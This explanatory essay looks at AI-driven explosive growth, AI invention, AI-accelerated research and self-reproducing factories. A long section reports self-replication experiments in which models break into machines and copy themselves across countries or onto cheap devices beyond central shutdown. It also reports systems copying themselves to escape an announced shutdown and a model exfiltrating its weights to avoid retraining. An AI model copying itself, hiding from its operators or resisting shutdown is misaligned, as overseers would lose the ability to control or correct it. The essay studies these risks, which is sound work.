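Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7 percent in total over ten years. He got this figure by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI would affect, a little under 5 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent.

The method is sensible for tools that do a few tasks more cheaply, but human-level AI would change both the share of work affected and the size of the savings. If it affected half of all work and cut costs by half, the same multiplication would give a one-off gain of 25 percent. The method counts each saving once and leaves out any loop in which cheaper research leads to further inventions, so the estimate is weak evidence about whether such a loop would make growth accelerate.

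Economists who forecast the distant future have also expected ordinary growth. In the most comprehensive survey that Davidson could find in 2021, every expert saw at least a 90 percent chance that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year, on average, until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1 percent. But the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century, did not mention advanced AI, and did not ask directly about extremely fast growth. The experts also rated their own expertise at only six out of ten. Their answers are more useful for judging growth if past trends continue than for judging what AI workers would do.

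Davidson also discusses the objection that growth of 30 percent a year, his threshold for "explosive" growth, is far outside experience. He replies that growth rates of 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent around 1900 were also unprecedented in their time. The figure for 1400 depends partly on the population guesses that Guinnane criticizes, so the more recent increase is a better precedent. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018, but it was catching up with richer countries and could adopt technology that already existed.

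The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such a take-off in economic data and found none. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come before about 2041. But he put the chance at more than one in three that robots able to do all human work would cause explosive growth. At 30 percent a year, output would grow 31-fold in about 13 years, while human-made mass took 120 years, from 1900 to 2020, to grow that much.

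## How far AI systems can invent technology

Models in which AI accelerates growth assume that AI systems can invent. Inventing a technology requires finding a problem worth solving, having an idea, testing it in the physical world and making it work at scale.

Synthetic fertiliser went through all of these. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of nitrogen for growing wheat. Fritz Haber worked out how to make ammonia, a nitrogen compound, from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, and demonstrated it on a laboratory bench in 1909. Carl Bosch's team at the chemical company BASF then spent about four years turning this into a factory process. They tested thousands of catalysts (substances that speed up a reaction) and redesigned the reactor because hydrogen weakened its steel walls until they burst.

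AI systems are now extremely good at finding ideas in a few fields. There is much less evidence that they can do the kind of work Bosch did.

### Solving problems that people have posed

AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. During a recent wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. The most famous of the solved problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 using internal versions of Claude, the company's AI model.

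*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open math problems and, in October, released papers on 372 of them, or about 9 percent. The company counted 63 percent of the 372 as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions to special cases. Each result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about 11 times that per result, or $1,000 to $11,000, which is no more than a mathematician earns in a month or two. It spent far more on some problems, using as many as 10,000 copies of its AI and millions of dollars of computing on a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

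Counterexamples, single cases that refute a general statement, made up only 21 percent of OpenAI's October results. AI might be expected to do best at finding them, because computers can test millions of candidates. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Few of these ideas are close to becoming technology. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners rely on, but it would save less than a billionth of the steps on any realistic amount of data. Aaronson had no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once mathematicians understood them. Finding uses for mathematics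 can take a long time. Number theory had few practical uses for centuries, until cryptographers built new forms of encryption on it in the 1970s.

### Choosing the problem

People had already posed these problems, some more than a century ago. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate endless new questions, such as asking for an extremely distant digit of pi, but that very few lead to further insight. He therefore sees a shortage of useful questions. At a rate of 32 solved every six months, the other 68 problems on djbinder's list would last about 13 months, although they are probably harder than the ones already solved.

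The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that AI has not shown it can create new concepts. He contrasts two early nineteenth-century mathematicians, Niels Abel and Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's concepts transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks established fields suit AI because people have already formulated the questions and developed many of the methods it needs. For example, the main contribution of one of OpenAI's most important October results was to make two existing methods work together.

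This is a fair account of what AI has done so far, but the field is moving quickly. AI made news in mid-2025 by matching the world's best high-school students at a mathematics competition. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that within a few years AI will also propose new conjectures and useful definitions. Klainerman calls that prediction irresponsible.

The ability to choose problems probably matters less for technology than for mathematics. People know that cheaper batteries and hardier crops would be useful, so AI systems could invent for a long time without finding problems of their own. Many inventions also combine things people already understand, but some depend on new concepts. Nobody could have designed a radio before physicists understood electromagnetic waves, so AI that could only recombine existing knowledge might eventually run short of major inventions.

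### Why mathematics and software came first

Computers can check mathematical proofs quickly and cheaply. Mathematicians write the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies every step. Of OpenAI's October results, 42 percent came with complete Lean proofs. According to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines long, far more than anyone could check by hand. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original question, but this can be a small job. For one of OpenAI's results on prime numbers, the statement is nine lines long.

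Fast checking helps developers train a system, because they can reward correct answers automatically. It also lets the system make many attempts and discard the failures. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and each check takes a minute, a computer can check 100 attempts in less than two hours. If each check takes a month in a laboratory, checking 100 attempts takes more than eight years, unless the laboratory can run many checks at once.

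Software has a similar advantage, because programmers can run a program to see whether it works. Security researchers can often confirm a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examines the number of flaws that researchers disclosed in 2026. AI received credit for most of the increase in disclosures for cURL and OpenSSL, two programs that much of the internet relies on, but for only a small share of the increase for Firefox and Microsoft's products.

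Discoveries of serious flaws generally sped up less than discoveries of minor ones. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used also grew much more slowly than the number of known flaws. The increase in output overstates the effect on the world, as it does for programmers who write far more code but release only somewhat more software.

### Testing ideas in a laboratory

A computer can't fully check whether a new protein will work. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules called amino acids, and many drugs are proteins that attach to a particular target in the body. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how OpenAI's general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. For one target, the model first proposed how a new protein might interact with it, then wrote programs to explore shapes and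 amino acids that would support that interaction.

A company called Onava made the proteins and tested whether they bound their targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) gives the results:

| What the model designed | Number tested | Number that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
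| New versions of fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The small proteins are the harder test, because the model had to design their shapes from scratch, whereas in the other two experiments it started with proteins that already worked. Two of the five targets accounted for 26 of the 35 successes, and another had only one, according to the Japanese news site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

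The model designed the small proteins with help from specialised biology models, which supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The success rate was 11 percent, which is impressive for a general-purpose model. RFdiffusion, a program built for protein design, had a success rate of 19 percent in its original paper, but the comparison is rough because the rates come from separate experiments. Onava needed to test only about nine designs for each success, and a laboratory can test hundreds at once.

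OpenAI's strongest internal model outperformed RFdiffusion on a computer test of designing proteins around a required structure, scoring 43.7 percent to RFdiffusion's 27.8 percent. But no laboratory had yet confirmed that result. OpenAI warned in an earlier article about a different protein model, *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, that such tests are often of limited value because it is unclear whether better scores lead to more useful proteins.

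Binding is also only an early step towards a drug. Researchers still have to test whether the protein binds only to its target, stays stable, has the intended effect and is safe. Later tests usually take longer and cost more, and the last ones need human patients.

AI can shorten this work by making better guesses, so that researchers need fewer rounds of experiments. Automated laboratories can also help by using robots to run more experiments at once and to work overnight. But neither makes cells grow faster or side effects appear sooner. If a plant breeder needed ten rounds of trials, each lasting a season, and AI cut that to three, the trials would still take three seasons.

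Human-level AI could therefore make experimental technology advance several times faster, though still more slowly than mathematics has recently. It is even harder to judge how quickly AI could make inventions work at scale. Onava's experiments needed only small amounts of each protein, and a process that works in the laboratory can fail in larger equipment, as Haber's did in BASF's first steel reactors. AI's success in mathematics is weak evidence that it could solve such problems quickly, because each attempt may require new equipment.

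### AI research

AI research is unusual because nearly all of it happens on computers. An AI company can think of a new training method, test it on a small model and use it in a large one without building a new kind of factory. If AI systems can carry an invention from an idea to ordinary use, AI research should be one of the first fields where they do it.

METR investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work.

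METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relied partly on an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

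The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make Anthropic's recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were closer to 1.3 or 3.

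METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and other causes, such as more staff and computers, would account for the rest. METR said this guess was substantially uncertain and thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed where they depended on missing evidence. It also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several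 plausible interpretations.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the missing material includes an analysis of bottlenecks ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is important if true, but readers have to take most of it on trust. One reason to take it seriously is that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

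In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which would mean Anthropic noticed the change late. The trend may become more difficult to track, because the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

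Even if the pace doubles once, it will keep rising only if each improvement leads to enough further research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The main estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, which computers can check most easily. It is less informative about a system's ability to decide what to study or to invent a completely different kind of AI.

### Whether AI research could sustain itself

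Shortly before METR published its findings, Klainerman argued that AI had shown nothing close to self-sustaining improvement. He accepted that AI can improve parts of the systems it depends on. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly changes its own coding software and tests the results, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms that help train the model it runs on. People set the goals and design the tests, though they do not have to approve each change. Klainerman considered this radically different from a process that continues without human direction.

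He compares it to the attempt to create life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have made many of the parts, including molecules that copy themselves in the laboratory, but they have not assembled a living cell. The parts have to keep one another working, and reactions that succeed separately can fail when combined. Similarly, combining an AI that writes better code with another that designs better experiments may not produce a research organisation that can run itself.

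METR's findings answer part of this objection because METR measured the progress of a whole company, not of one component. If most of the acceleration came from AI, then better models were already helping produce better models, and the benefits persisted when people combined the parts. But Anthropic's staff still chose the company's goals and directed much of the research. The findings are therefore good evidence for a feedback loop that includes people, but provide little evidence about whether it would continue without them.

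The comparison with life also has a weakness. An AI company already works and can automate one task at a time while people do the rest, whereas chemists who try to create a cell from scratch have nothing that works until the last part is in place. A closer comparison is one of Klainerman's own examples, in which researchers in 2010 put a chemically made genome into an existing bacterial cell and the genome took control of the cell. Gradual replacement does not require anyone to build a complete self-improving system in one step, though it could still stall if some human tasks proved very hard to automate.

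Klainerman also asks how a system that pursues a fixed objective could make discoveries on the scale of calculus or general relativity. Nobody can write down a score that rises steadily as a physicist gets closer to a theory that doesn't exist yet. But a simple objective can produce abilities that aren't part of it. Natural selection favoured only survival and reproduction, and it produced people who discovered calculus and general relativity. That took an extremely long time, so the example is little help in predicting how soon AI could do the same.

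AI could speed up invention a great deal even as a tool that people direct, so the size of its effect may not depend on whether the process can sustain itself. Klainerman's objection matters more for predictions that AI research will soon advance rapidly without people. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Extending a short trend is a poor way to predict when the last human tasks will disappear, but if Todd is right, researchers will soon be able to test the objection directly. Even the self-sustaining AI that Klainerman describes would need a supply of computers and electricity.

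## How far AI systems can copy themselves

To copy itself, an AI system first has to copy the file that holds its model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The copy then needs a computer with enough memory to hold the weights, a program to run the model, and another program, called a harness, that turns the model's text into actions such as typing commands.

Memory is often the hardest requirement to meet. A model used in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has 122 billion weights, takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two high-end chips. Some of the largest commercial models may have more than 5 trillion weights, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). At the same size per weight, a model with 5 trillion weights would need about 60 chips with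 80 gigabytes of memory each.

An AI system that can copy itself will not necessarily do so without being told to. Most experiments on digital copying instruct the system to copy itself, so they measure only its ability.

### Copying on instruction

In late 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first widely discussed experiment on AI self-replication, reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They told two AI systems, both built on open-weight models, which anyone can download, to copy themselves on the computer the systems were already using. An attempt succeeded only if it produced a separate running copy with the same functions. The system based on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials, and the one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine.

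Some failures were basic. In one trial, a system ended its attempt by shutting down the program running its own model. But the researchers asked the systems to pass the instruction on to their copies, and in some trials the copy made a further copy. That meets the definition of self-replication, though the computer already held every file the systems needed.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) then ran a harder experiment, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. In it, 32 systems had to copy themselves into a separate software environment that behaved like another machine. The researchers supplied the login details but left out some of the necessary software, so the systems had to work out what was missing and install it. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two each succeeded in seven. The smallest successful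 model had about 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a personal computer.

AI systems that scored higher on a general test of AI ability also copied themselves more often (a correlation of 0.69). This suggests that copying mostly takes ordinary computer skills. If so, AI systems will get better at copying themselves as their general ability improves, even if no developer aims for it.

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced in April 2025, covers more of what a system would need outside a laboratory. It separately tests skills such as obtaining weights, passing a bank's identity checks, buying computing power and keeping a copy running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models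 did better at obtaining money and computers than at installing a copy and keeping it running.

Success at separate steps can make self-copying look easier than it is. A system with a 60 percent chance of completing each of four consecutive steps would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time, unless it could retry failed steps. AISI judged in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed at copying themselves in real conditions.

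### Spreading from machine to machine

In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at the safety group Palisade Research, tested the whole process at once. A system had to get into another computer without being given a login, install a working model there and start it. The success rate rose sharply between model generations:

| Model | Released | Success, excluding refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
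| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

GPT-5.4's two figures differ because it refused more than half the time. A system may be able to copy itself and still refuse to.

None of these six models copied itself. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' weights on their own computers, so the researchers gave the models the weights of an open Qwen model to install instead. The 81 percent figure therefore shows how well Claude could install a different model, which was worse at the task than Claude.

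The open-weight models did copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single high-end chip, succeeded in 33 percent of the runs it did not refuse. In a separate demonstration, it received one instruction on a machine in Canada and copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made a third in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

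That chain was a single success. In a longer series of trials with a larger Qwen model, the second copying step succeeded 9 percent of the time and the third 6 percent, again excluding refusals. A population grows only if each copy makes more than one further copy on average before someone shuts it down. At a 6 percent success rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts to produce one more on average.

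The target machines were also easy to break into. Each had one simple, deliberate weakness, and the system's instructions gave its location. Nobody was defending the machines. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable machines that are powerful enough to run the model.

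In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, another expert points out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine where people work with AI models, and that copying takes 30 to 60 minutes while companies typically take days to notice an intruder. Both points seem right, because staff in an ordinary office would probably notice the transfer, while those in a data centre full of AI chips might not. The newest model in the experiment dates from March 2026, so the success rates are probably out of date.

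Smaller models could run on many more machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. The model ran slowly. The researchers also simulated a network of eight such devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, copied a working system to all eight in four of five trials. Small models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence.

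Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They estimated that a population of such models would double every few days and would be hard to eliminate because it would have no central off switch. According to Nolan, Gregory Kurtzer, who runs a software company, objected that the researchers had told the systems to spread and had left the target devices open to anyone. This is a fair criticism of the headline, but the experiment is still useful evidence that the copying itself no longer requires a data centre.

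### Whether AI systems tend to copy themselves

By late 2025, AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Other researchers have seen systems copy themselves without being asked, but in situations that encouraged it. In one test, Pan and colleagues gave a system a file with notice of an upgrade that would permanently shut it down, and the system copied itself to another machine. Nobody had told it to replicate, but its instructions were to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing work, and copying itself was an obvious way to do that.

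In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 AI systems on realistic jobs, such as keeping an online service running under heavy load or a threat of shutdown. Air and colleagues report that more than half tried to copy themselves under this kind of pressure. This may be weak evidence of self-preservation, because human engineers also start extra copies of a program when a service is overloaded.

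Training can make a model much more likely to try to copy itself. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in a control condition.

Training a model on a description of what it is can change how often it approves copies of itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, asked five open-weight models whether to approve a complete copy of themselves that would not improve the work. The models approved 15 percent of the time. Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on statements that it was its weights, with no mention of wanting anything. These versions approved 53 percent of the time.

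Most of that increase was not specific to the model's own copies, because approval of an equally pointless copy of an unrelated system also rose, from zero to 29 percent. The model's preference for copying itself over another system grew only from 15 percentage points to 24. The models were also answering questions about imagined situations, which is weaker evidence than an attempt to copy. Still, the result suggests that developers could create a tendency to replicate without intending to.

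### Why exact copies do not evolve

In living things, natural selection maintains the tendency to reproduce, and Alfred Marshall expected selection to act on machines too. But selection needs inherited differences, and copying a file exactly produces none. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, therefore looked for ways a language model could reproduce with variation.

One experiment began with tiny models that had memorised a short program. When prompted, a model wrote out the program, which built a new model and trained it to memorise the same text. The model sometimes made a mistake as it wrote, and its offspring inherited the altered program. Most mistakes broke the program, but a few improved it.

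Hintze started a population of 100 from a model that copied its program poorly, and gave each member the same computing budget. Members that copied themselves accurately and used less computing to do it left more working offspring. After 16 generations, the share of exact copies among a typical member's offspring had risen from 5.5 percent to 92 percent. Selection produced this improvement through two mutations that no one had chosen. One made the model slightly larger, and the other made it learn faster.

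In another experiment, models passed on their weights directly, and the program that copied the weights also made small random changes to them. Most changes were harmful, so a model that stopped making them had an advantage. In 12 of 100 populations at the highest mutation rate, a mutation disabled the line of code that caused further mutations. Exact copies then took over, and those populations stopped evolving.

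These models had learned little beyond their own program. Hintze next tried to reproduce a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The parent generated text, and its offspring, a new model with random weights, learned to match the parent's predictions. After two billion tokens, which took about two days on a high-end chip, the offspring had learned the reproductive program almost perfectly. But on standard tests, it beat random guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did.

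Qwen3-0.6B has 600 million weights, and a model with 5 trillion has more than 8,000 times as many. Reproduction by teaching is far too expensive for large models at present, and it loses knowledge that copying the file would keep. Hintze suggests that it would be cheaper to copy the weights and then train each copy further on material that it inherits and alters, but he did not test this.

AI systems can improve without variation between copies, because developers can design a better model and copy that one, which is much faster than waiting for useful copying errors. But exact copying removes one way a drive to reproduce could arise by accident. Selection could still favour some existing models, since one that spread more readily than others would become more common, even though its copies would all be the same.

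### More copies, but no more computers

Suppose a million undefended computers could run a certain model. If the number of copies doubled every hour, a single copy would fill all of them in 20 hours. Filling ten million would take only about three hours longer. In either case the population would then stop growing. Faster copying would make it reach this limit sooner but would not raise the limit.

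Using weaker devices raises the limit somewhat. If each copy needs 15 television boxes, a million boxes could run about 67,000 slow copies. A program can also spread to devices too weak to run a model. In a design researchers describe on the site CleverHans, these devices send questions to stronger machines the program has already taken over. The stronger machines still do all the computing, so the weak devices extend the program's reach but add little thinking capacity.

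Ordinary business already produces far more copies than any of these experiments. An AI company loads the same weights onto many machines and starts more instances when demand rises. Palisade's chain made three copies, whereas Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI alone was equivalent to millions of workers. Commercial models need neither the ability nor the tendency to copy themselves, because people and simple software copy them, and customers pay for the work the models do.

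The experiments therefore matter more for who controls the copies than for how many could run. A company can switch off its own instances, but it may not be able to find copies that have spread to other people's machines. The size of AI's effect on the world probably depends more on whether it can pay for computers than on whether it can break into them. Air and colleagues put the rent for a machine that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Any copy whose work earned more than that could pay its own rent, if someone let it have an account.

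When a copy of an AI system rents a computer, it takes an existing machine from another user. If many copies do this, rental prices rise, which gives companies a reason to build more chips, data centres and power stations. The number of copies can then grow only as fast as this construction allows.

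## How fast machines could build more machines

To do this construction without people, machines would have to make every kind of machine they depend on, including themselves. People once doubted that a machine could logically copy itself, because it seemed to need a complete description of itself to do so. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

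The mathematician John von Neumann found a way around this in the late 1940s. In lectures published after his death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he imagined a machine floating in a large container of loose parts, which it could pick up and join together. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on such machines, describes its three units. A building unit reads a tape that describes a machine and builds that machine. A copying unit duplicates the tape, and a control unit coordinates the other two. If the tape describes these three units, the machine produces a second machine like itself, with its own tape. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the copying unit duplicates it without following its instructions. Living cells also use DNA both as instructions to follow and as text to copy.

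How hard it is for a machine to reproduce depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann warned that parts that are too large make the problem trivial, while a designer who starts with single atoms has to deal with too much physics. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Copying software is similar, because the copy runs on a computer that is already complete.

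*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a summer 1980 NASA study of whether a factory could reproduce on the Moon using only local rock and known industrial processes. The team imagined landing a 100-tonne "seed" that would grow into a factory able to copy itself within a year. At that rate, the factories would weigh as much as everything humans have made, about 1,100 gigatonnes, after 33 years. But according to the book, the team chose 100 tonnes because NASA could plausibly launch that much, and nobody had worked out how small a self-copying factory could be.

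The main engineering problem was achieving what the team called closure, the ability of a factory to supply all its own materials, parts and assembly methods. Earlier studies had concluded that 90 to 96 percent of a lunar factory's mass could come from the Moon. Even at 96 percent, every 100-tonne copy would need 4 tonnes from Earth, and a thousand copies would need 4,000 tonnes. The parts sent from Earth would probably include the hardest ones to make, such as computer chips.

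Closure is easier on Earth, because no single factory has to achieve it. As Butler pointed out in *Erewhon*, a whole industry can reproduce itself even if none of its machines can do so alone. The world's industry already makes everything it needs, with people doing much of the work.

### The work that people still do

Chip plants are probably the hardest part of this industry to reproduce. In modern plants, carriers on ceiling tracks move silicon wafers between machines, but technicians still install and repair the machines. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns, and it relies on thousands of suppliers.

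Large iron mines in Western Australia need fewer people on site because they use driverless trucks and trains. Staff supervise these vehicles from a control room in Perth, and mechanics still maintain them. Solar farms need few people to run them but many to build them. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but people still drive nearly all lorries.

Robots could take over much of the remaining work if AI could control them well enough. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that control has been the main obstacle for decades. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. Remote-controlled arms have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that machines can do skilled physical work when something intelligent controls them.

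Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reports that current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Many other humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because companies make them in small numbers. Repairing a chip-making machine is much harder than folding laundry, so human-level AI could arrive well before robots can do all the physical work.

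### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

People could do the physical work in the meantime. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages of growth. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally extremely small machines build things atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same stages in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

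Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. Output would rise that much if, for example, former office workers doubled the physical workforce, step-by-step instructions doubled what each worker produced, and better machines multiplied output by another 2.5.

Better instructions alone would probably achieve much less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant, according to Binder's more detailed series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He thinks AI could close about a third of that gap, raising the average plant's output by around 17 percent. Most of a tenfold increase would therefore have to come from more workers, more equipment and new technology.

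Davidson and Hadshar expect that once robots replace the workers, robot factories will double about once a year with present-day physical technology. To do that, the factories and the mines and power stations that supply them would have to produce a second full set of equipment each year, as well as replace whatever wore out. Binder reached a similar figure from economic data.

The estimate of days or weeks for the last stage comes from biology and from experience curves, which describe how production costs fall as manufacturers make more of a product. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 20 percent less time than the one before, the first 18 doublings would take just under five years and the 19th would take about a week.

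This calculation depends on steady improvement through all 18 doublings, which would increase the number of machines about 260,000-fold. Experience curves for products such as solar panels show improvement over many doublings, but mostly in cost, and a cheaper factory doesn't necessarily take less time to build. Biology shows that fast reproduction is physically possible, but not that engineers could build useful machines that reproduce so quickly. The estimate for robot factories is much better supported, because it relies on machines that already exist.

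### How fast an economy could double without human workers

Binder calculated the doubling time from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict US steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder used US tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, along with data on each industry's buildings and equipment.

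An imaginary economy with one product shows how the calculation works. Each unit of yearly output uses up a units as materials and d units to replace worn-out equipment, and it requires b units of equipment. If the economy turns everything left over into new equipment, it grows at the rate

g = (1 − a − d) ÷ b

If a is 0.5, d is 0.1 and b is 0.7, growth is 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 57 percent a year, and output doubles every 1.2 years. If people consume 0.38 of each unit, only 0.02 is left for new equipment, and growth falls to about 3 percent. Today's economy resembles the slow case because extra factories are of little use without people to work in them, a limit that robots would remove.

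With many industries, a, d and b become large tables, and the calculation, which von Neumann also devised, finds the mix of industries that can grow together at the fastest steady rate. In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1 percent of US output to about 17 percent, and construction rises from 4.7 percent to nearly 20 percent.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds one cost or delay at a time. These are the doubling times in years:

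| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Also the cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Also construction and delivery delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Also a large share of output for people to consume | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Running machines around the clock still allows time for maintenance. Binder says an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. He found similar growth rates for other rich countries, so the result doesn't depend on anything unusual about the United States.

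The calculation assumes that AI and robots can do every job, and that a $30,000 robot replaces about four full-time workers because it works day and night. At a wage of $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Making robots and computers ten times as expensive raises the doubling time in Binder's series from 1.2 years to 2.1 with plants run as they are now. That is a considerable slowdown, though Binder writes in the article that it would not change growth significantly.

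Today's economy would also need several years to reach the fastest-growing mix, because it makes too few of the machines that build other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that US energy output would take about four years to double after full automation, then about two years to double again. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year.

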